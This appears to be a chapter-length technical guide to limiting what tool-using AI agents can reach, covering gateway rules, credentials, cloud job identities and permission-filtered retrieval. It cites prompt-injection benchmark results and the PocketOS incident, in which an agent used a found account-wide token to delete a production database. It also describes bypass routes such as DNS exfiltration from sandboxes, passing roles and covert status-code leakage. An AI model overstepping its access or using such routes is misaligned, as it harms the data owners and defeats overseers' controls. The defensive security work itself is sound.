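Progent's 1.0% attack rate on AgentDojo came from the rules the model wrote, not from user approval, because Shi and colleagues set the system to approve every expansion, as a careless user might. The first policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. On ASB, another prompt-injection test with ten kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, GPT-4o, now an old model, both acted as the agent and wrote the rules.

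Argument rules can't stop an attack that uses only permitted arguments. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a way to turn a company's written policy into such rules, reports examples. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, attacks on a Gemma model succeeded in 46.5% of cases without the rules. With the rules, AgentDojo counted no successes, but some injected payments still went to payees already known to the system. In the office tasks, a Llama model carried out deletions ordered by the attacker in nine cases.

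AgentDojo can also overstate how often attacks succeed. In the Slack tasks, it reported a 10.5% success rate against the Llama model protected by the rules, although no malicious call had run. It sometimes counts an attack as successful when the agent only attempted a call or wrote text without using a tool.

Strict rules also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a small test of a gateway on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 20 attacks per condition. Both models resisted the attack without any defence, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent. It still blocked seven calls that would have helped the attacker. But with the gateway, both models completed only 80% of ordinary tasks, down from 100%, because it refused a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

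### Five levels of least privilege

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a survey of 89 sources, treats arguments as one of five levels at which to apply least privilege.

| Level | What it limits | Example at Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Which tools the agent can see | The compute agent sees only the three job tools |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | The reporting agent can use send_email only when a report is ready |
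| Argument | The object, recipient, amount or other value | start_job accepts two programs and at most 20 machines |
| Data | How much of a result reaches the model | read_record removes bank details before returning a customer's record |
| Delegation | What authority a helper agent receives | A helper that summarises text gets no permission to write |

The data level is easy to miss because most checks happen before a call runs. The search agent may be allowed to read a customer's record, but the database row could contain a bank account number that isn't needed to answer any staff question. Software can remove that field before returning the row to the agent. For document searches, the equivalent filter should run inside the index.

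### The credential

The server behind read_record needs a credential to open the database. If it uses one password for every agent, requests from the search agent and the compute agent reach the database under the same account. A mistake in the gateway's role table then exposes the sales figures. Larkmoor can instead give each agent its own machine identity and have the server use that identity for the request. The compute agent's identity has no rights in the database, so its call fails even if it passed every earlier check.

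A narrow credential limits the agent on every route to the database, including ones nobody thought of. However, it permits any use of the rights it grants, and it doesn't help if the agent finds a broader credential elsewhere. Issuing, renewing and revoking a separate credential for each agent also takes work, and some services don't offer scopes as narrow as the job requires.

MCP's authorization rules cover part of this. They build on OAuth, a standard in which a service gives a client a token with a stated scope instead of a password. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the revision of 28 July 2026 requires the client to name the server each token is for and to check who issued it. An agent can start with a narrow scope, because if a call needs more than the token allows, the server returns an error and the client can ask for a wider scope.

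These rules apply between the client and the MCP server. They don't require an agent to pass narrower rights to a helper, and they don't record which task a call belongs to or preserve the link to the person who requested it. The scopes describe API operations. A server can check that a token permits read_record, but MCP has no rule about which tables are acceptable or whether the previous call makes this one dangerous.

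### How one token decided the PocketOS case

AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the PocketOS deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent had no delete_volume tool to hide or block. It used a command line to send a deletion request, with the domain token it had found, directly to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder, Crane, as writing that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known how much the token could do.

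In Railway's published account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found the token on the user's machine and that Railway treated the request like any other authenticated one. He disputes that all Railway tokens have such power. This one covered the whole account, the widest scope available, and PocketOS could have chosen a narrower one. He concedes that the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious.

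A narrower token might not have been enough. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a project, and a project token can cover a single environment such as staging. As he describes them, these scopes limit where a token works but not which operations it allows. A staging token would have protected the production database. But PocketOS needed to manage domains for its live services, and a production token that could do that could presumably also delete a volume. Only Railway's fourth option, OAuth for outside applications, has what he calls granular permissions. Changing a domain is a transaction type in the 1992 sense, but the ordinary tokens apparently could not be limited to it.

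Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data back. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, early messages from Railway had suggested that recovery was impossible. Railway keeps disaster backups at another site. Abdelwahab says the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which may be why Crane believed they were gone.

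### The receiving service and the network

The PocketOS case also shows how the service receiving an agent's request can limit the damage. When someone deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it, but a deletion requested through the API took effect immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both. The delay would not have stopped the agent from requesting the deletion, but PocketOS could have undone it. It costs Railway little, since the company only has to store deleted data for two more days.

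At Larkmoor, the receiving service is the database, which can refuse a request from the compute agent's account even if the request bypassed the gateway. Cloud platforms offer similar checks. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, each agent runs under a service role, and each function that carries out the agent's actions has a policy that lists the roles that may call it.

A service that receives an agent's request can usually identify the account behind it but not the reason for it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a calendar assistant that reads an invitation with a hidden request to email salary details to an outside address. A check at the mail service receives a valid token and an external recipient, so without more information it must either refuse all external mail or let this message through. A check beside the agent can trace the address to the invitation,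 but a helper agent that calls the mail service directly would bypass it. The survey therefore recommends using several enforcement points together.

The last place to stop the call is the network. Larkmoor can allow the compute agent's machine to connect only to the gateway and block connections to the database. The agent then can't connect to the database from that machine, even with a stolen password. But the network rule checks only the destination, so a forbidden request to an allowed destination still goes through. At PocketOS, a network rule would have helped only if the agent's staging work didn't require the same Railway address. Larkmoor also has to keep the list of allowed destinations up to date, and a missing entry can break legitimate work.

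### Confining the tool server

All these measures restrict the agent, but the server that provides a tool may itself be faulty or malicious. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBound*, point out that many MCP servers run on the same machine as the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges. In their example, a server that supposedly looks up places on Google Maps instead connects to a different internet address, which its code assembles from character codes.

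AgentBound follows Android's approach, in which an app declares the permissions it needs. Each MCP server gets a manifest, a file that lists the resources it may use, such as certain files, network addresses or secrets. An enforcement engine runs the server without changes to its code and blocks access to everything else. If the manifest for the map server lists only Google's address, the hidden connection fails.

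Bühler and colleagues collected the 296 most popular MCP servers and showed that software can generate manifests from a server's source code. They sent 96 of the manifests to the servers' developers for review, and the developers who replied judged 80.9% correct without changes. The rest needed correction, so a company should review a generated manifest before relying on it. In tests with malicious servers, the engine blocked most of the threats and added an average delay of 0.6 milliseconds.

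A manifest can't distinguish proper use of a permission from misuse. The server behind read_record needs the database, so its manifest must allow the connection, whichever agent calls the tool. AgentBound would therefore not stop the compute agent's call.

### When one tool can do almost anything

Everything so far assumes that a tool's name indicates roughly what it does. A shell, a web browser or a code interpreter is a single entry in the tool list, but it allows many transaction types. If Larkmoor gave the compute agent a shell to investigate failed jobs, the role would gain only one tool, but the agent could then read files, connect to other machines, and perhaps delete storage with any credential it found. OpenCode's planning mode has this weakness because the agent can still use the command line.

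Argument rules help little here because the argument is a whole program. A rule could refuse commands that contain the word "delete", but a script can assemble that word from pieces, as the fake map server did with its address. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty with browsers. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and it makes no sense to write a policy in those terms because the same click might post a comment or delete a project, depending on what is on the screen.

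One response is to run the general tool in a sandbox, where the operating system limits access to files, processes and network connections regardless of the command. A sandboxed shell that can't reach the database can't read the sales figures in it. But the sandbox's rules cover files and hosts, not business purposes. If they let the agent reach the mail server to send a customer's report, they also let it send a stolen contract.

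Narrow credentials also limit what a general tool can do, and they can allow one operation while blocking another that looks identical at the network level. They work only if the service offers a suitable scope and nobody leaves a stronger token where the agent can reach it. Browser agents are hard to restrict this way because they often work in a session where the user is already logged in. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box, but the session may let it do everything the user can.

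One possible solution, ceLLMate, checks the requests the browser sends to the website instead of the agent's clicks. Posting a comment produces a recognisable request, whatever the agent clicked. The method needs information from the website's developers about what each request means, and deriving the right policy automatically from what the user asked the agent to do remains an open problem.

The third reply is to replace the general tool with specific ones. Instead of a shell, the compute agent could have a tool that returns the exit code and memory use of one failed job. This restores meaningful names and arguments, and the agent may lose little, as PRISM's test without the terminal showed. But someone has to build and maintain each replacement, and no fixed set will cover a coding agent whose job is to write and run new programs.

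Replacing a general tool with predefined ones also works only if the agent can no longer reach the general one. An agent that has a shell and finds a token can still contact Railway directly, as the one at PocketOS did, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that the predefined tools on Railway's MCP server make it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

Larkmoor has no shell among its twelve tools, but start_job is close to one because it runs a program on rented machines. Limiting start_job to two approved programs prevents the agent from submitting its own code. Those programs still need the sales figures, so the account the job runs under determines which data it can reach.

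## Keeping a compute agent away from data

The compute agent no longer has search_documents, read_record or export_table, and the gateway refuses any call to them. But these measures don't restrict the code in jobs the agent starts. That code runs on a rented machine and sends requests directly to databases and storage, bypassing the gateway. If those systems accept the requests, the agent can still reach the data.

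### Where a job gets its permissions

When start_job runs, the cloud provider sets up a machine, loads the program and attaches an identity, the account under which the machine acts. Google calls this a service account. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls it a role, which is different from the roles Larkmoor gives its agents. Programs that use Google's client libraries sign in as the attached account automatically, according to Google Cloud's *Attach service accounts to resources*. The storage service then checks the permissions of that account, not those of the agent that started the job.

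A compute job therefore involves three sets of permissions.

| Whose permissions | Who normally sets them | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| The compute agent's | Larkmoor | Starting, stopping and checking jobs |
| The job identity's | Larkmoor | Whatever the code in the job does |
| The platform's own accounts | The cloud provider | Work the cloud service does for the customer, such as creating machines |

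Google calls the accounts in the last row service agents. They are easy to overlook because, according to Google Cloud, they don't appear in a project's list of service accounts, and the permissions page shows them only if the administrator ticks a box. Larkmoor's inventory has to include them because a job can run under one. On Google's AI platform, a custom training job uses a service agent unless the customer names another account. According to Google Cloud, the platform's default service agent can access file storage and BigQuery, Google's database for analysis.

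Other Google services create a default account for the customer. Depending on the organisation's settings, this account may automatically receive the Editor role, which Google Cloud describes as highly permissive and does not recommend for production. Organisations created after 3 May 2024 have a setting that blocks the automatic grant, but older ones may have to turn it on themselves. The same agent running the same job could therefore expose much more data at one company than at another because the first company's organisation was created earlier.

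### From 1/6 to 3/6

The compute agent scored 1/6 for blast radius because start_job was its only high-risk tool. Suppose its jobs run under an account that Larkmoor's back-office programs also use, which can read the database and the secret store. A job can then copy a whole table to a file, as export_table does, and fetch a stored password, as read_secret does. Counting these as reachable gives

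BR = |{start_job, export_table, read_secret}| / 6 = 3/6, or 50%.

The agent's list of tools has not changed. If the machine can also connect to any internet address, the job can send out what it reads. This is equivalent to send_email, so the score becomes 4/6.

The calculation assumes that whoever controls the agent can influence what the job's code does. The gateway makes this much harder by restricting start_job to two programs, but that may not be enough. An approved program might take a database query as a setting, one of its software libraries might be malicious, or a developer might later add a general-purpose program to the list. If any of these happens, the job identity determines how much damage follows.

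### The right to attach an identity

According to Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication*, starting a job under a chosen account requires permission to create the resource that runs the job and permission to attach the account to that resource. Google calls the second permission iam.serviceAccounts.actAs, and the AWS equivalent is iam:PassRole.

AWS gives the example of Alice, a user who has no permissions in its storage service, S3. If Alice can pass a role with S3 permissions to another service, that service can use S3 on her behalf when it runs her job. Larkmoor's compute agent is in the same position as Alice. To prevent this, the administrator names the roles a user may pass and can add a condition limiting which service may receive them. In most cases, AWS advises against a wildcard that covers every role, because the user could then pass a role far more powerful than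 their own.

AWS checks for iam:PassRole only when someone attaches the identity, which for most services happens once, during setup. Someone who can later change the code on the machine can use its identity without that permission. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) reports an example on Google Cloud involving Ray, a library that spreads a computation over many machines. Users with the platform's read-only Viewer role could get full control of a Ray cluster's main machine and, through that machine's service agent, read and write storage and BigQuery data. Larkmoor should therefore let its agent start new jobs but not modify existing machines or open a command line on them, and it should test what "read-only" roles permit.

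Some Google services also used to let users attach accounts without checking that they had permission. Google Cloud now requires the check, but the old behaviour remains in some organisations whose users relied on it, until an administrator disables it.

AWS doesn't log the passing of a role, so an investigator who wants to know which identity a job used has to look at the log entry for creating the resource that received the role. On Google, the logs of some service agents include the person or account that created the job.

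### A policy for the compute agent

Here is a policy for jobs that need no company data, such as a test on invented figures. The notation is simplified. On a real cloud, its four parts would be separate settings.

```
# 1. The compute agent's account
allow  start job         if image in [weekly_forecast, backtest]  # approved copies only
                         and machines <= 20 and hours <= 15
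allow  stop job, status  if project == "forecasting"
allow  attach identity   if identity == "forecast-job"            # one named account
                         and receiver == "job service"            # and only for jobs
deny   storage, database, secrets

# 2. The forecast-job account, which the job runs under
allow  write status code
deny   storage, database, secrets

# 3. The jobs' network
deny   public addresses, outbound connections

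# 4. The forecasting project
limit  1000 machine-hours a week, then refuse new jobs
```

An image is a packaged copy of a program and everything it needs to run. The policy should identify each approved image by a fingerprint of its contents, because someone with access to the image store could put different code under the same name. The compute agent must not have permission to write to that store.

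AWS has a close counterpart to the line that attaches the identity. One of its sample policies allows iam:PassRole only for one named role, and only when that role is passed to EC2, the AWS service for renting machines.

The "deny" on data appears twice because the agent and its jobs use different accounts. If it applied only to the agent's account, that account would look harmless in a review, but the agent's jobs could still read everything.

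Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* describes organisation-wide rules that can stop agents from creating public addresses. Another Google product, VPC Service Controls, draws a boundary around a company's cloud services. Google Cloud's *Managing access for deployed agents* says VPC Service Controls blocks all public internet access for a deployed agent but leaves Google's own services available. VPC Service Controls does not work with Agent Gateway, Google's gateway for agent traffic, so a company that uses the gateway has to restrict the network another way.

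Spending needs a weekly limit as well as a limit for each job. A job that runs 20 machines for 15 hours uses 300 machine-hours. An agent that started it fifty times would use 15,000, and every request would comply with the policy. A budget alert alone is a weak control, because billing figures usually arrive late and an alert doesn't stop a machine.

The cloud blocks the agent's account from starting any job that needs more than 20 machines, even if a staff member has approved it. The staff member has to start the job from their own account.

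### Permission boundaries

Larkmoor's policy works only until someone loosens it. If a forecast fails at night, for example, a developer may give the forecast-job account access to the whole database to get it working again. A permission boundary guards against this.

AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* defines a boundary as the most that an account's own policies can grant it. The boundary itself grants nothing. In one example, a user's boundary allows operations on storage, monitoring and rented machines, but her only permissions policy lets her create other users. She can do nothing, because no operation appears in both.

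AWS can apply further limits to one temporary session or to the whole organisation. For permissions that come from an account's own policies, the result is

effective permissions = account's policies ∩ boundary ∩ session limit ∩ organisation limit,

with any explicit "deny" overriding the rest. The boundary has to be on the forecast-job account. Putting it on the compute agent's account would not limit the jobs, since they run under a different identity.

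A developer could also get around the boundary by creating a new job identity without one. In AWS's example, an administrator lets a colleague create users only if the colleague attaches a specified boundary to each, and AWS refuses the request when he forgets. Larkmoor can require the same for every new job identity.

Explicit denials are worthwhile because a boundary doesn't limit every grant of access. Some AWS resources, such as stored secrets, can have their own policies that grant access. In the example, a user can read a secret because the secret's policy allows it, even though his boundary doesn't mention secrets. He still can't open a storage location that his boundary explicitly denies. For roles, the boundary limits a grant made to the role but not one made directly to one of the role's sessions. The explicit "deny" on secrets in Larkmoor's policy covers both cases.

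Google has a similar feature, the principal access boundary, which limits the resources an identity may reach whatever its other permissions. Google also has separate deny policies, which are worth testing before use. According to its comment, a sample policy in Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* stops agents from creating or deleting storage buckets, which hold files in Google's cloud. But the policy actually denies permission to delete buckets and create roles, so an agent with permission to create buckets could still do so.

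### What Unit 42 found on Google's Vertex AI

The accounts that a cloud provider supplies can defeat a careful role design. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a case in Vertex AI Agent Engine, a Google service that runs customers' agents. The OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* classifies the case as an AI incident.

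The researchers built an agent with a malicious tool and deployed it in a controlled environment. By default, the agent ran under a Google-managed service agent, an account that could list and read every storage bucket in the customer's project, even if the agent's task needed only one file.

The account also had access to some of Google's own material. The researchers downloaded private images that make up part of the service, saw the names of others they hadn't known about, and read deployment files that mentioned internal projects. One file named a restricted Google bucket, but the account could not open it. Google told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering production images, so an attacker could not use this access to plant code in other customers' agents.

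The account's access token also had scopes that covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit those scopes. To reach these services, the account would also have needed permission, which it did not have by default. Unit 42 calls the scopes a latent risk because a later grant of permission would have made them usable.

In response, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources the service uses. It also changed the deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. Google advised customers to supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs.

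Unit 42's experiment shows what code inside the agent could reach, but not that an outsider could get that far by prompt injection. That would also require a tool that runs code or makes arbitrary requests. Palo Alto Networks sells products against this kind of risk, but other researchers had already reported the main problem. In January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson of the security company XM Cyber showed that someone allowed to update an existing agent could use the same service agent to read stored files, chat sessions and the agent's saved memories. Google replied at the time that the service was "working as intended". Tenable's *Hidden Risk in the Default Roles of Google-Managed Service Accounts* reports that the service agent for Cloud Functions, which runs short programs, also had default access to all of a project's buckets.

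Google has since added a better option, which is to give each agent its own identity. This is available in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which Vertex AI became part of in April 2026. The identity starts with permission to write logs, call models and use the agent's own sessions, memories and sandboxes. Access to other data needs a separate grant. Google recommends this option, but the customer has to request it when creating the agent. As of June 2026, agents still use the shared service agent by default, according to Google Cloud's setup instructions, *Set up the environment*.

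The new identity's credentials normally work only from the agent's own runtime, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. Malicious code running inside the runtime can still use them, so the permissions still have to be narrow.

### A similar default at Amazon

In November 2025, Unit 42 told AWS about a comparable problem in the AWS starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service that runs agents. The toolkit sets up an agent and creates the role the agent runs under. That role had permissions across the whole AWS account instead of just the new agent's resources.

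An attacker who took over one agent could start any other agent and download its packaged code. Reading another agent's memory required an identifier the attacker would not normally know, but Unit 42 found one inside a downloaded package.

The role could also use every code interpreter in the account. These are sandboxes where agents run code, and each has its own role. As with the compute agent, an agent with no access to a database could therefore reach it by running code in an interpreter whose role has access. The interpreter already has a role, so the agent doesn't need to attach one and a rule on iam:PassRole would not stop it. The company therefore also has to limit which interpreters each agent may use.

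AWS replied that nobody should use the automatically created roles in production, and added a warning to the documentation. AWS recommends that customers create a narrow role for each production agent. A small company that follows the quick-start instructions and never reads the warning would presumably still get the broad role.

Unit 42 had also found that code running in AgentCore's interpreter could bypass the sandbox's network restrictions through DNS, the system that translates domain names into addresses. Code can put data into the name it looks up, and the lookup carries that data to whoever runs the domain. Larkmoor's ban on outbound connections should therefore also cover lookups of outside names.

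### When a job needs data

Larkmoor's real forecasts need sales figures, so a job whose identity has no data access couldn't produce them. The company can give a job the data it needs without giving the agent any.

1. An ordinary program copies the sales figures for one customer's forecast into a new dataset and leaves out everything the forecast doesn't use, such as bank details.
2. The compute agent calls start_job for weekly_forecast. A launcher, a small program without a language model, takes the next customer from a schedule that the agent can't edit.
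3. The launcher mounts that customer's dataset for this one job, so that it appears to the program as a read-only folder. It also creates an empty results folder.
4. The job reads the figures and writes its forecast to the results folder. It can write nowhere else.
5. Another program checks that the results contain only dates, products and predicted quantities, then passes them to the reporting agent. The launcher removes the mount and deletes the copy.

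The storage rule now denies the forecast-job account access to everything except the two folders. The compute agent decides when the forecast runs but can't choose the data or open the results. Google uses a similar division in a sample system, where only one agent may query the warranty database, and it returns a status such as "Covered" to the agent that asked.

The blast radius goes back to 1/6 if the launcher works correctly. The launcher has more access than the agent, since it can open any customer's dataset, but it is a short program that accepts only a program name and a number of machines. Larkmoor has to keep an extra copy of the data and do some work whenever a forecast needs a new field.

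Giving each customer a separate job identity would also keep the datasets apart, but it may not be practical. Google Cloud supports accounts limited to a single table or bucket, but its AI platform allows at most 20 custom accounts per project, region and service, and Larkmoor has 200 customers. On AWS, the launcher could use one role and open a temporary session for each job, restricted to one customer's data. The job must then have no broader role attached.

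Google's platform also makes an exception for batch inference, in which a trained model processes many records at once. It still reads storage and BigQuery through its own service agent, even when the customer has configured a custom account. If Larkmoor ran its forecasts as batch inference, restricting the custom account would not restrict the data the platform could read.

### What job status and logs can reveal

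The compute agent still receives some information from each job. The most likely leak is an error message in the log that quotes the sales file. Logs can also reveal where to find other private resources. In the Vertex AI case, deployment logs contained the names of the private Google repositories that Unit 42 later opened.

Larkmoor therefore keeps the full log for staff and has read_job_status return only one of eight fixed codes, such as "running", "input missing" or "out of memory". This makes the agent less able to diagnose failures. If one malformed record stops the forecast, the agent can report an input problem, but a person has to find the record.

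Even fixed status codes can carry data if someone has put malicious code into the job. A status with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a job that returns one of eight codes can leak at most 3 bits. A 16-digit bank card number has about 53 bits and would take at least 18 jobs to leak this way, while a single line of free text could carry all of it. Running time and memory use also give some indication of a customer's sales, because a customer with more sales usually needs a larger job. For Larkmoor these risks are small compared with the risk from error messages, but a company with more sensitive data might round or withhold the time and memory figures.

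### What a confused compute agent can still do

An agent that can't read data can still waste money and delay work. If it misreads a temporary failure as a reason to restart, it may run the same forecast repeatedly until it reaches the weekly limit of 1,000 machine-hours. The cloud then rejects the forecasts that customers are waiting for. Larkmoor can reserve some of those hours for scheduled forecasts and limit how often the agent may restart a forecast.

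Stopping the wrong job also wastes machine time and delays the customer's report. If a forecast needs 20 machines for twelve hours and the agent stops it after ten, Larkmoor loses 200 machine-hours and needs another 240 to run it again. Since the policy already ends every job after 15 hours, the company could require a person's approval before the agent stops a forecast earlier than that.

Repeated runs could also replace a good forecast with a new one. The separate results folder for each job prevents this, although someone still has to decide which forecast the customer gets. The compute agent could still ask the search agent for the sales figures, and no cloud policy on jobs can prevent that.

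## Limiting what a retrieval agent can search

If the compute agent asks the search agent for sales figures, the answer depends on what the search agent may retrieve and whose permissions the search uses. The list of tools doesn't determine either, because search_documents and read_record return whatever the underlying systems allow.

### Where a permission check can go

A document search involves some preparation and then five steps for each question.

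| Step | What happens | Possible permission check |
|---|---|---|
| Indexing, in advance | Software splits documents into passages and stores each with its numerical representation, or vector | Store a label saying who may read the passage |
| Query | The search service receives a question | Establish who is asking |
| Embedding | A model turns the question into a vector | None |
| Index search | The service finds passages with similar vectors | Search only permitted passages |
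| Ranking | The service orders the matches and keeps, say, the top ten | Remove forbidden passages |
| Return | The passages enter the language model's input | Ask the source system whether the person still has access |

Once a passage is in the model's input, the only remaining safeguard is to check the answer, and such checks are weak. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, tested a filter that removes any run of eight words matching a protected document. It stopped all copying of longer passages. But an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model, because the filter didn't catch paraphrases.

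### An index that answers for anyone

Larkmoor's indexing program runs under an account that can read every contract, report and internal note. The index stores the text of these documents but doesn't store their permissions unless someone arranges it. An analyst who can't open the folder of pricing terms can therefore ask the search agent about them and get the relevant passages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "a search that does not know who is asking". It adds that early releases of several vector databases had no authentication. Storing vectors instead of text would not help much, because researchers have recovered most of a passage's text from its vector.

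Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, measured how often a retrieval system exposes one team's documents to another. They put 300 invented documents from a finance, an engineering and a legal team into one system and made 300 queries for another team's material. Without a permission check, 98–100% of these queries returned at least one forbidden passage, and with a check, none did. They also tried 90 queries containing prompt injections, such as a claim to be an administrator. Without the check, 80% retrieved forbidden text in one configuration and 62% in another. With the check, none did, because it doesn't depend on the wording of the query.

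The zeros are unsurprising, since a correct filter on correct labels always excludes forbidden passages. The check added about 19 milliseconds, while the model took several seconds to answer. Arceo and Narsing also stress that the check has to run on the server. If the user's own program applies the filter, someone who alters that program can skip it.

Larkmoor can also limit what the indexing account can read. Microsoft describes a setup for SharePoint, its document-sharing product, in which the indexing program starts with no access and an administrator grants it one site at a time. But copying permissions as well as documents may require more access. According to Microsoft, the built-in indexer in Azure AI Search, its search service, needs full control of all SharePoint sites to read both documents and permissions. An account with that much access needs at least as much protection as the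 index.

### Separate indexes, or labels in one index

One way to restrict a search is to build a separate index for each staff role, containing only the passages that role may read. A query can't return a forbidden passage because the index doesn't contain any. However, a passage open to several roles must be stored once for each role. If Larkmoor has 40,000 passages and the average passage is open to three roles, it must store 120,000 copies. In tests reported in *HoneyBee* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), separate indexes for each role took 27 times the storage of a single index.

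The alternative is one index with a label on each passage. Microsoft's *Security filters for trimming results in Azure AI Search* explains how to add a field listing the users or groups who may read the document, then filter every query on that field. The service can filter before or during the search, so that it picks the top ten from permitted passages only, or afterwards, by removing forbidden passages from the results.

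Filtering before the search takes some care with common vector indexes, which link each passage to similar ones so that a search can follow the links. If the filter excludes most passages, the search may run out of links to follow. Some newer indexes add extra links to prevent this.

Some systems compromise between one index and many. HoneyBee groups documents by the roles that can read them and copies only some of them. It answered queries up to six times faster than a single index whose results are filtered after the search, but used 1.4 times the storage. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026) reports that its grouping method is at least eight times faster than HoneyBee. A company of Larkmoor's size probably doesn't need either method, since 40,000 passages are few enough for a single filtered index.

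### What filtering afterwards costs

Suppose an analyst is allowed to read 5% of the passages, and these are spread evenly through the ranking. If the service takes the top ten and then filters, it keeps 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 permitted passages on average. It keeps none in about 60% of queries (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and the agent may then tell the analyst that no such document exists. If the service filters first, it returns ten permitted passages, provided the analyst has access to that many.

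The service can compensate by fetching more results before it filters. The documentation for OpenFGA, an open-source authorization system, suggests fetching two or three times the number needed, which is far too few when only 5% of the results are permitted.

| Results fetched | Permitted, on average | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 10 | under 0.01% |

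Fetching 200 gives ten on average, but the service would have to fetch a little over 300 to get at least ten in 95% of queries.

Han and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate the cost of a search. They define an inflation factor

λ = ⌈passages in the index / passages in the index that the role may read⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. At 5%, λ is 20, so a search that normally keeps 50 candidates while looking for the best ten must keep 1,000. When a role can read most of the index, λ is small, and Han and colleagues find that one shared index with filtering afterwards is then cheaper than dividing the data.

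Permitted passages are rarely spread evenly through the search results. They may cluster near the top, because a sales analyst mostly asks about sales, but they can also cluster near the bottom. Arceo and Narsing fetched five times as many results as they needed and measured the share of the right passages left in the top five after filtering. It was 100% with 100 passages in the system, 10% with 1,000, 1% with 10,000 and 0.2% with 50,000. Their test was harsher than the calculation above, in which the size of the collection makes no difference because the spread is even and the permitted share is constant. In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), filtering after the search lost nothing, because there were only eight distracting items and the search fetched twenty.

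That study also shows that forbidden passages can crowd out useful ones. Without restrictions, 82% of 100,000 assembled inputs contained something the user was not allowed to see. Checking permissions before ranking removed all the forbidden passages and raised the share of relevant, permitted items in the top five by about 30 percentage points.

Filtering passages after retrieval can be as secure as filtering before it, as it was in Arceo and Narsing's system, but only if no component uses or stores the passages before the filter removes them. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Namboothiri in which fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of queries. The filter also has to run every time. *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) reports a simulation of 1,000 queries in which two (0.2%) leaked when the application applied the filter and none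 did when the database applied it. The difference is small, but it fits the general advice to put the filter where programmers can't forget to apply it.

### Wrong labels and old permissions

Every method so far relies on correct labels. Liu and colleagues describe systems that infer permissions with a language model instead of reading them from a record. One such filter scored 0.89 over 389 queries on F1, a measure that combines missed and false matches, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another missed about a quarter of confidential cases when the question didn't name the project. Larkmoor should therefore copy its labels from the permissions on the original folders.

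Copying can also go wrong. According to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*, the service handles up to 32 permission entries for a file in one type of Azure storage and up to 1,000 in SharePoint, and it may not enforce entries beyond those limits. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Managed Knowledge Base adds APIs and console support* (2026) announces an API call that tests whether a given user can access a given indexed document. Larkmoor could test a few sensitive files this way after each indexing run.

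Copied permissions also go out of date. If indexing runs every night and an employee loses access to the finance folder on Monday morning, the search agent may keep quoting that folder to them until Tuesday, or longer if the indexing run fails. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own design and suggests indexing regularly and using SharePoint notifications to trigger indexing when permissions change.

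Another solution is to check permissions twice. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026) describes a product that filters on copied permissions before the search, then checks with Google Drive that the user still has access to the documents found. The second check catches revoked access immediately. It can't add a document that was just shared with the user, because the outdated filter has already excluded it. This error is safer than exposing a document the user shouldn't see, but it may puzzle someone who has just received access.

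The live check adds a request to each search and fails when the source system is down. If Azure AI Search can't evaluate permissions, it returns an error instead of a partial list, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

None of this removes text that is already in a conversation. If the employee asked about the finance folder on Friday and continues the same session on Monday, the passages retrieved on Friday are still in the model's input. Arceo and Narsing recommend checking authorization again at every turn. A simpler option for Larkmoor is to end all of a person's sessions when their access changes.

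### Rows and columns

The other search tool, read_record, works on tables. Databases such as PostgreSQL offer row-level security, which adds a condition to every query so that it returns only the rows a user may see. Zhong and colleagues show how to do this with one table listing each user's roles and another listing what each role may read. Column limits hide particular fields, such as the bank details that read_record leaves out. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) warns that PostgreSQL sometimes applies the user's search condition before the security rule, so differences in response time can reveal the contents of hidden rows.

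*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) separates three checks for an agent that queries such data: whether the user may see the customer or other entity, whether their role covers that area of the business, and which fields to hide. Software outside the model should make these checks before the query runs. Sometimes it has to check access to the customer even earlier, before the agent asks the user to clarify a name. If an employee asks about "Northgate" and two customers have similar names, the agent might list both and ask which one they meant, revealing a customer the employee isn't supposed to know about.

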